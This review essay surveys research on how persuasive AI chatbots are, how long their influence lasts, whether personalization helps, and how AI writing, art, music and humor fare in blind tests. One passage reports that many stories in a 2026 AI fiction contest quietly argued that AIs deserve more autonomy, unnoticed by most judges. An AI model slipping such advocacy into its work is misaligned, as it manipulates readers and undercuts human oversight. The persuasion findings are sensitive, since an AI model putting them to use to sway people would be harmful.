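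Speech is slower than reading. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words per minute, although people can follow speech at up to about 275, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*. A voice assistant would therefore deliver fewer claims in the same time, but it could use tone and timing, which this calculation leaves out. Video could add charts and faces. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding only a small advantage for political video over text, so the format alone may not change much.

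A more serious problem for the estimate is that an AI could choose its claims better. Reading speed limits how many claims a person can take in, but not how persuasive each one is. An AI that learned to pick the three facts most likely to change a given person's mind could become more persuasive while writing less. The calculation gives a rough medium ceiling for the current approach of supplying many facts, but we can infer little from it about other approaches.

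### Raising money for Save the Children

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no reliable relationship between their effects on attitudes and on behavior. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst for getting them to sign a petition. If the AI's advantage consists of supplying information, it might have disappeared when people were asked to act.

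In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with real donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to the charity.

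Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who did gave larger amounts.

The AI had a larger advantage here than it did on opinions, and it was competing with professionals working for a cause they knew well. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, though, because they had to type to strangers, without the voice and presence that fundraisers usually rely on. The AI also had a strategy that earlier research had found effective for changing behavior. Because at most £1 was at stake, the experiment can't show whether the AI would do as well at getting people to sign up for £20 a month.

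It isn't clear why the AI did so well. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The biggest difference, 15 points, was in helping people plan how they would act. But someone who has just decided to donate may look back on everything in the conversation more favorably.

### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, the researchers asked everyone the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had a small but significant lead of 1.5 pp. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, meaning they hadn't published a plan for it before the study began. Participants in the donation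 experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

The AI's effect faded less than the humans', with about a seventh of it remaining compared with about a twentieth of theirs. One worry is that the AI's long, instant messages may overwhelm people before they can think of objections. That might have made its effect fade faster, since opinions formed with little thought tend to fade quickly.

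Because the effect fades, how high the ceiling is matters less for a single conversation. If a seventh of the effect survives after ten months, an AI twice as persuasive as today's would by then have shifted opinions only about 2 percentage points more than today's would. More conversations might renew or add to the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

The results also come from paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, and AI seems to have much less influence in ordinary use, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports. The chat rules may also have held back the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker who could use ready-made answers would be faster.

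Most importantly, every persuader was a stranger to the listener. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may give more weight to two sentences from her longtime doctor than to 37 claims from a stranger in a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

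## Differences between people and the gain from personalization

Besides being trusted, a friend has the advantage over a stranger of knowing what the listener cares about. An AI could learn some of this from a questionnaire, old messages or the conversation itself. Personalization means using such knowledge to fit a message or a work to one person. Campaigners call it microtargeting when they choose political messages by voters' traits. How much personalization can add depends on how differently people respond to the same thing. If everyone found the same joke funniest, a comedian would gain nothing by knowing who was in the audience.

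### Choosing for everyone and choosing for one person

Suppose many people rate many songs. Each rating has five parts:

rating = overall average + leniency + shared appeal + private appeal + noise

Leniency is how generously a person rates songs in general. Shared appeal is how much higher people rate a song, on average, than other songs. Private appeal is specific to one person and one song, such as the extra pleasure Ana gets from a tune her grandmother used to sing. Noise is the part of Ana's rating that would change if she rated the same song again next week.

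A radio station that plays one song to everyone can choose it only by shared appeal. Private appeal averages to zero over a large audience, because shared appeal in the model includes any liking that people have in common. Leniency raises all of a person's ratings equally, so it doesn't help with the choice either. Someone picking a song for Ana alone can use both its shared appeal and its private appeal to her.

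The difference is easy to calculate if appeal follows a bell curve. Take the SD of shared and private appeal combined as the unit. The best of 10,000 songs for one person is then about 3.85 SD better than a typical song, on average. For a single song that everyone hears, the gain is smaller:

gain from one common item = gain from each person's own best × √(shared fraction of the variance)

If shared appeal makes up half of the variance, this comes to 3.85 × 0.71, or about 2.7 SD.

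| Candidates | Each person's own best | One common item, half shared | One common item, a quarter shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 SD | 1.1 SD | 0.8 SD |
| 100 | 2.5 SD | 1.8 SD | 1.3 SD |
| 10,000 | 3.85 SD | 2.7 SD | 1.9 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 SD | 3.4 SD | 2.4 SD |

Adding candidates has diminishing returns. Going from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected best from about 2.5 to 3.85 SD above the mean, and another hundredfold increase adds only about 1 SD. Knowing the listener can help much more. If only a quarter of the variance in how much people like songs is shared between them, the best single song for everyone out of a million does slightly worse than the best of 100 chosen separately for each person with perfect knowledge of their taste.

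These figures assume a perfect judge and songs that differ independently. Songs from one AI model tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 of them might offer no more choice than a few hundred from different writers. But if great hits are more common than a bell curve implies, a long search would find better songs than the table shows.

### Why a better work still loses votes

Disagreement also limits how often a better work can win a vote. Suppose song A is one shared SD better than song B, and shared and private appeal vary equally. For any one listener, private appeal may favor either song, and the difference between two private appeals has an SD √2 times as large as that of one. A therefore wins with this share of listeners:

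share preferring A = Φ(1 ÷ √2) ≈ 76%

Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Almost a quarter of listeners prefer B, and none of them is mistaken. If shared appeal accounts for only a quarter of the variance, the share who prefer A falls to 66%. Noise would bring both figures closer to 50%.

Even a large improvement can look unimpressive in such a vote. The common song chosen from 10,000 would beat the one chosen from 100 with 83% of listeners when half the variance is shared, and with 71% when a quarter is. A 71% win rate could therefore mean that one songwriter is slightly better at something people agree about or much better at something they disagree about. Choosing a song separately for each listener removes the limit, since nobody would prefer the common song to their own favorite from the same collection.

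### How much of taste people share

Researchers separate private taste from noise by having the same people rate the same things twice. If Ana gives a painting 6 out of 7 both times and most people give it 3, she probably likes it more than they do.

Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, found that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste in judgments of attractive faces. Earlier researchers had given the impression that people largely agree about faces. Honekopp thinks they misread Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average is. Private tastes cancel out in an average, so the average can be very reliable even when individuals disagree a lot. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average photograph ratings of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individual participants correlated at only about 0.40.

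Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Honekopp's method to art. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and then to rate them all again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

| Source of the variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
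|---|---|---|
| Shared appeal | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private appeal | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small changes between the two sessions account for the rest. Private taste made up 74% of the total for paintings and 36% for faces, or 79% and 44% if leniency counts as taste.

Applying the bell-curve formula to these numbers gives a rough forecast. The painting out of 100 with the most shared appeal would score about 1.7 points above average on the seven-point scale. Each woman's own favorite would score 3.4 points above average, twice as much. For faces, the figures would be 2.7 and 3.4. The average painting scored 3.2, so the favorites would average about 6.6, and a better collection could hardly raise that because the scale stops at 7.

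The other half of the women guessed what people in general would like. Their average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98 with the first group's, but for the paintings the correlation was only 0.64. Ordinary people evidently know which faces others find attractive but are much less sure about abstract art. An AI with records of what millions of people enjoyed might have an advantage there, even when choosing one work for everyone.

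Other studies also find that people agree less about art than about faces. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reviews work by the neuroscientist Edward Vessel and colleagues, who found 66% agreement between people about faces, 29% about landscapes, 12% about architecture and 8% about visual art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes a second task in which people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. They again agreed most about faces and little about art or architecture, so the result doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. Vessel suggests that judging a face or a landscape is more likely to affect daily decisions, which would lead people to value similar features. The pattern may extend to music, since *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices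 is highly idiosyncratic* found strong individual preferences for voices.

The exact percentages depend on which items people rate. If all the paintings are about equally good, shared appeal varies little and private taste looks more important. Leder and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing both liked and disliked pictures. The shared fraction could be larger among works by an AI if some were far better than anything researchers have used.

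### What a twin reveals about taste

An AI can use a person's private taste only if it can predict it. Twin studies show how hard this might be. Germine and colleagues (2015) collected ratings from hundreds of twin pairs for *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes*. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed those ratings and found that stable differences between people, including how leniently they rate, accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes.

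Averaged over the three kinds of image, identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64, only slightly higher than the 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, and most grew up in the same home. Someone who knew a person's age, sex, family background and entire genome might therefore still miss much of that person's individual taste. Knowing which pictures that person had already enjoyed would probably help more, and recommendation services often use this kind of information.

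### Trials of political microtargeting

Persuasion fits the same model. Leniency corresponds to a person's general openness to persuasion, shared appeal to how persuasive a message is across people, and private appeal to the fit between one message and one person. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reanalyzes data from a study of personalized advertisements. People differed hugely in how persuasive they found the ads. The differences between ads were smaller, and the differences due to personalization were smaller still.

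Individual differences in response are harder to measure for arguments than for paintings. A person can rate the same painting twice, but they can hear an argument for the first time only once, and nobody can observe what they would have thought without hearing it. Researchers therefore check whether a message affects some groups more than others, or whether tailored messages do better on average.

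*The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The effects were small regardless of the ad's sponsor or the viewer's party. A later correction changed eight numbers but no conclusions. Harukawa (2021) points out that targeting can add little if everyone responds alike.

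Some ads work better than others with people in general. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It found that the differences between ads were small but meaningful, and that common theories of persuasion did little to predict them. A campaign could therefore gain by testing many ads and showing the best one to everyone, without knowing anything about individual voters.

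*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) combined such tests with machine learning to work out which message suited which kind of person. In the first experiment, targeting outperformed other strategies by an average of 70% or more, but mainly on one of two policies. The advantage was smaller in the second experiment, which used targeting to choose which policy to talk about. According to MIT Sloan, targeting by several traits, such as ideology, age and moral values, did no better than targeting by one.

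That study used machine learning to choose among ready-made messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new 200-word message for each participant, using up to nine facts about the person. These messages shifted opinions by an average of 4.83 pp, compared with 6.20 pp for messages GPT-4 wrote for a general audience and 3.12 pp for messages based on false information about the reader. The effect of the tailored messages didn't differ significantly from either of the others, and adding more facts about the reader made no clear difference.

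GPT-4 may have been bad at tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged what groups believe, or treated members of a group, such as Democrats, as if they all held the same opinions. Readers may well be put off by a message that stereotypes their group.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages on immigration and on teachers' political views. The messages shifted opinions by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points in total, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so it could have missed a gain half as large as the whole effect.

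The levers study was large enough to detect much smaller gains. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization:

- They put the person's starting opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with these opinions and reasons, along with nine facts such as age, gender and party.
- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose the replies.

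On average, personalization added 0.43 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 pp in any study. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 pp, so personalization accounted for very little of the effect.

However, the chatbot used for comparison could already see what people wrote to it. Someone who objects that a policy is too expensive gives the chatbot more information about what might persuade her than her age and gender would. The 0.43 pp is therefore the gain from supplying extra information in advance, and the total benefit of adapting to a particular listener could be larger.

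### Where researchers found larger gains

In the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a personalized GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters. This comparison combines the benefit of the personal data with any advantage that GPT-4 had anyway. The 81.2% is GPT-4's 64.4% win rate expressed as odds, since 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. Some researchers still describe personalization as decisive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites this experiment and attributes the whole increase to the personal data.

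The psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tailored messages to people's psychological profiles. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report that these messages were significantly more persuasive than unpersonalized ones. They think that different ways of defining and applying personalization may explain part of the conflict with the levers study.

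Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found a consistent benefit in four studies of ads matched to readers' personalities. They calculated that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people, or 11,405 if every ad went from the worst possible match to the best. But they counted anyone who rated an ad above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale as persuaded, and, as mentioned earlier, personality matching tends to affect such ratings more than behavior. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings about the tailoring did not remove the benefit.

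*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments on chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change their decisions to donate. Part of the disagreement about personalization therefore seems to come from what researchers measure, because the larger gains appear mostly in how people judge messages. The evidence is also thin, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

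### Whether the methods know too little about people

Defenders of personalization can reply that these trials gave the AI too little information about each person. Nine questionnaire answers reveal much less than years of someone's emails. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) partly accept this. They expect some future experiments to find an advantage from personalization, and say that finding one may require richer data and more complex methods. They also defend their choice of traits, arguing that political campaigns can get voters' age, race and party more easily than their psychological profiles.

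The variance model shows why partial knowledge might achieve so little. Suppose an AI knows every item's shared appeal but can only guess its private appeal, and call the correlation between the guesses and the truth its accuracy. Then

gain = expected lead of the best item × √(shared variance + accuracy² × private variance)

With 10,000 items and half the variance shared, the gain rises from 2.7 SD with no private knowledge to 3.85 SD with perfect knowledge. An accuracy of 0.3 raises it only to 2.8 SD, about a tenth of the way, and an accuracy of 0.5 raises it to 3.0 SD. Most of the benefit comes when the AI knows a person very well, so weak results from personalizing with basic facts don't rule out a large gain from much better knowledge.

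The same formula gives the levers study's 0.43 pp gain from personalization under two very different sets of assumptions. In the study of single messages, the messages' effects had an SD of about 3.4 pp. If the private fit between message and person varies just as much, and the AI picks the best of 12 messages with an accuracy of 0.4, personalization would add 0.43 pp. With perfect knowledge, it would add 2.3 pp, or 5.4 pp if the AI could choose among 10,000 messages. But personalization would also add 0.43 pp if private fit had an SD of only 1.4 pp and the AI already had perfect knowledge, in which case better data about people would add nothing.

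If private fit were large, more information about people should increase the gain from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts looked for such an increase, as did Tappin and colleagues, and neither team found one. This is only weak evidence against a large private fit, because extra demographic facts may reveal little that the first one didn't. Private taste in pictures is real, and even an identical twin's taste predicts it poorly, so a test that used only age, gender and party might well fail to detect it.

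Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did mobilize particular groups. A campaign can use such differences by choosing whom to contact, even if everyone contacted gets the same message. Knowing who is generally open to persuasion is very useful for choosing an audience, though it doesn't help in choosing a message.

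Personalization seems to offer more in art than in politics, but the evidence for each is of a different kind. Repeated ratings show directly that most stable taste in abstract art is private, so an AI that learned each person's taste could gain a lot, but they don't show how much of that gain an AI can achieve. In politics, researchers have measured what AI gains from personalizing with limited information, and it is small. There may also be less to gain in politics, since a little-known fact about a policy could be new to almost every voter. Akbulut and colleagues found that AI influence differed between public policy, finance and health, and between Britain, the United States and India, so trials on British and American policy questions may be a poor guide to how much personalization could add elsewhere.

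## Blind tests of AI writing, pictures, music and jokes

A blind test hides who made a work, so people judge only the work itself. How well an AI does depends on whose work it is compared with. Matching the average person is fairly easy, since most people have never written a short story. Matching professionals is harder, and surpassing the best work ever made is harder still. Only an AI that surpassed the best work would be superhuman in the strict sense. Researchers have often compared AI with ordinary people and working professionals, but seldom with the greatest works in a field.

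### Imitating famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is one of the strongest comparisons of AI with trained writers. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programs, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers got 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. They earned $75 a passage and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

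For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. They cut the works into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to turn each summary back into the author's words.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by an AI. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The middle column is converted from the paper's odds ratios.

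| Judges and question | AI with the writers' instructions | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The writers rejected the AI's prose almost three times out of four when the model had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, they slightly preferred it. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author. The earlier failure seems to have come largely from the style that chatbots normally write in, rather than from a limit on AI's ability to write literary fiction. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary AI passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about a sixth of the link between how detectable a passage was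 and how much the writers disliked it, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

The human writers were imitating other authors, though, and might have done better in their own voices. The fine-tuned models also produced only 30 passages, one for each author. The passages were short, and a good page is much easier to write than a good novel.

Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says creative-writing students preferred AI imitations of famous writers to the writers' own work. In the published experiment, the AI beat talented imitators of Han Kang but wasn't compared with Han Kang's own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that they left out the famous writers' own passages because judges might have recognized them or found them online.

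### What experts and ordinary readers look for

General readers liked the AI's passages even before fine-tuning, when the writers strongly disliked them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked both groups for their reasons. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One reader of a David Foster Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace was famous for very long sentences. The writers more often discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed.

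The writers also agreed with one another about writing quality much more than the general readers in the larger study did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the general readers scored about 0.1. General readers may have very different tastes from one another, or they may have been close to guessing. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody judged the same pair twice.

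Agreement among experts doesn't prove them right, since people who attend similar programs learn similar standards. Their judgments were also less secure than they had thought. In interviews, the researchers told 21 of the writers which of their preferred passages came from AI. One realized they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over more unusual writing. Another was "pretty horrified". An expert who compares ten pairs of excerpts in a sitting may fall back on the same shortcuts as an ordinary reader.

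### Short stories and self-published novels

The results are similar for complete stories. In *Bot or not*, an experiment by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues, 1,498 adults each read one short story by either a person or ChatGPT. On average, they rated ChatGPT's stories as better and more absorbing. Another 905 people read one story of each kind and did no better than chance at telling which was which.

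PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test in which the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words each, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. Readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) cautioned that his colleagues normally write long series, while AI does best at very short fiction. In *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blogger called only one of the eight stories competent. A human had written it, but readers gave the most votes to an AI story that the blogger thought atrocious.

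Novels for sale provide a test in which people spend their own money. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to sales on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20.0% of titles but only 12.1% of early sales. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. The average AI-heavy book therefore sold about half as many copies:

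(12.1 ÷ 20.0) ÷ (71.7 ÷ 62.9) ≈ 0.53

The gap was a little wider among the best sellers. About 6% of the books without AI text were in the top 5% by sales, compared with just under 3% of the AI-heavy ones. A few AI-heavy books still did very well, and the most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. AI-heavy books had grown to about a fifth of sales by the second quarter of 2026, but their share of new releases was also rising, so the growth doesn't show that they were getting better.

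Sales are an imperfect measure of how much people enjoy a book, since most buyers pay before they read it. Sales also depend on the cover and the advertising, and an author who spends a year on a novel may put more work into these than someone who publishes one every week. Even so, AI has evidently crossed the professional threshold for some books in some genres, though not with its typical novel.

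### Pictures and advertisements

In a 2024 blind test by Scott Alexander, about 11,000 readers of his blog looked at 50 pictures, half of them made by AI, and the median reader identified 60% correctly. AI made readers' two most frequent favorites and six of the top ten. Alexander selected the pictures himself, so the AI pictures were better than its usual output. He also selected the human paintings, which spanned several centuries, but a respected painting doesn't necessarily look attractive when seen on a screen for a few seconds.

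Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, used seven image generators to produce more than 10,000 marketing pictures. People rated the best generators' pictures above human-made ones for quality and realism. The researchers then ran banner advertisements that people saw more than 173,000 times. The most successful AI picture got up to 50% more clicks than a professional stock photograph.

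Stock photographs are professional work, but they are a weak comparison because photographers make them to suit many customers, while the AI pictures were made for this campaign. An increase of 50% can also be very small in absolute terms. For example, if clicks rose from 4 per 1,000 viewers with the photograph to 6 per 1,000 with the AI picture, 994 of every 1,000 viewers would still not click on the AI picture. Still, generating many pictures and keeping the one with the most clicks is a cheap way to improve advertisements, and it doesn't require a theory of what people like.

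### Music that few people choose to play

Most listeners can't recognize AI music. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to identify which were entirely AI-generated. People who guessed would have failed 87.5% of the time if a single mistake counted as failure, so the 97% is less dramatic than it sounds. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), an experiment with songs from the music generator Suno, found that listeners did better when the human and AI songs resembled each other, and that they relied on vocals and technical flaws.

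AI music is hard to detect, but that hasn't made it popular. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, with fraudsters using software to play their own tracks and collect the royalties.

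Deezer's figures mainly show a ceiling on the reach of AI music, not on its quality. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners never come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar recordings, and most new songs by humans get hardly any listeners either. To compare quality, a streaming service would have to recommend unlabeled AI songs and new human songs equally often, then count how many people played each kind again.

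### Jokes, memes and cartoon captions

Even an old chatbot could be funnier than most people. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public to complete the same comedy tasks, such as inventing funny meanings for acronyms. About 70% of raters preferred ChatGPT's answers. In a second study, ChatGPT wrote headlines in the style of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper written by professional comedians. Students gave the two sets of headlines about equal ratings on average, although somewhat more of them preferred *The Onion*'s overall.

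People remember and share the best jokes, so average ratings miss something important about humor. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared memes made by people, by AI, and by people working with AI. The AI's memes were the funniest on average, but among the top few, the funniest were made by people working alone. An AI that is reliably quite funny can have a higher average than a group of people whose jokes are mostly bad and occasionally brilliant, without ever writing the best joke.

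*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 250 million ratings of captions from *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest and found that GPT-4 and Claude did worse than the top human entrants. But each of those entrants had beaten thousands of others, so a fair comparison would use the best of several thousand AI captions. That would require a judge who could recognize the best one.

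Professional comedians were unimpressed by the chatbots of 2023. Mirowski, Love and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 20 comedians for *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, and one compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The comedians knew that AI had written the material, which may have made them judge it more harshly. They also blamed the chatbots' safety training for removing offensive or risky material. Models have improved a lot since then, so these studies are weak evidence about how well the latest ones could compete with a professional. None of the studies tested stand-up before an audience, where delivery and timing can matter as much as the words.

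### Poems that beat the classics

Several headlines have suggested that AI already surpasses the greatest writers. The best-known experiment, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), used ChatGPT 3.5 to imitate poets including Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath, and showed the imitations alongside real poems to people who mostly knew little about poetry. The readers liked the imitations better when they didn't know who had written each poem, as Mounk recounts in *The Third Humbling of Humanity*. Readers with more experience of poetry were no better at spotting the AI's poems.

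Mounk also describes a poll on the social network X, in which a fan of the classics posted four translations of a passage from the *Odyssey*. GPT-4o's translation got over twice as many votes as the most popular of the other three, which were by eminent translators. But the votes for human translations were split three ways. If each of the three had got 19% and GPT-4o 43%, GPT-4o would have had over twice as many votes as any of them, even though 57% of voters chose a human translation.

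A *New York Times* quiz tried this with famous prose. According to its introduction, which Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* reproduces, the AI first chose a strong piece of existing writing and then wrote its own version. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an essay on LessWrong, lists how readers divided between Claude Opus 4.5 and five well-known authors:

| Author of the human passage | Readers who preferred Claude's |
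|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 65% |
| Cormac McCarthy | 50% |
| Ursula Le Guin | 49% |
| Elizabeth Bishop | 48% |
| Hilary Mantel | 44% |

Claude's only clear win was over Sagan, an astronomer. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an overall result of 54% for the AI among more than 86,000 readers. These five figures average 51%, and the difference may be because the counts come from different days.

The essay's author preferred the human passage every time and explains why. McCarthy's narrator compares war to stone, and everything he says about war is also true of stone: it was here before people, it lasts, and what people think of it makes no difference. Claude wrote that "a fever brought down will rise again somewhere" to illustrate that every cure has a cost, but if the fever comes back, the cure has failed. One commenter, however, thought Claude's passage about letters with hidden meanings was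 really good and found several hidden meanings in it.

These tests don't show whether AI can exceed the best work ever made, because readers in blind tests can prefer lesser poems to great ones. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names. As a reader of Max Read's newsletter points out, the students consistently liked the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent. If a mediocre human poet can beat Whitman in such a test, an AI that does so may be no better than that poet.

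The classics also owe their reputation to a different kind of reader. A poem can survive for centuries because one person in fifty loves it and keeps rereading it, while the other 49 would rather have something simpler. A majority vote counts every preference equally, however strong, so the mild preference of the 49 outweighs the one reader's love of the poem. Differences in taste would therefore limit the win rate of even a much better poem. Quiz passages of 60 words leave out whatever a writer achieves over 300 pages. An imitation of Whitman also can't have the effect that Whitman had on readers who had never seen anything like his work.

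Comparisons with great authors have mostly been small as well. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Even if all 20 agreed, that wouldn't establish whether AI surpasses Moravia, because the one story may not be among his best. A better test would be to ask many keen readers which works they love most, have an AI write new ones for them, and ask a year later which they had reread.

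### When readers see many AI works

A blind test usually shows each person only a few works, so it can miss faults that appear when someone reads dozens. On first reading, one critic thought the stories in a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction were "not slop" but also "not especially good" (*The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*). The blogger Gwern then noticed that a large fraction of them worked as allegories about chatbots, typically about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy. He remarked that most judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semifinalists (quoted in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*).

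A reader might find one such story original, but not the tenth. A commenter on the LessWrong essay made a similar complaint about style, saying that the five human authors in the *Times* quiz all sounded different, while Claude always sounded like Claude. This sameness limits what a person gets from a year of reading, even if each work would win a blind test. Fine-tuning on different authors would probably help with style, but it might not help with themes that come from the model's other training.

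People who read a lot of AI text also learn to recognize it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles. In *Bot or not*, people who said they knew a lot about AI were better at identifying its stories, but people who knew a lot about fiction weren't. Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which German university lecturers correctly identified only 57% of AI-generated academic texts.

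### What the words "made by AI" change

Telling people that a work came from AI makes them like it less. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and some were told that a human had written them. The researchers varied the form, the emotional tone, and whether the characters were humans, aliens, animals or robots, and the AI label lowered ratings every time. They also tried presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator. "What surprised us most was how incredibly 'sticky' this penalty is," said Justin Berg, one of the researchers, in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

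The penalty depends on whether readers believe AI wrote the story. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI label hurt stories by people as much as stories by ChatGPT. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings in *Bot or not* went to AI stories that readers thought people had written.

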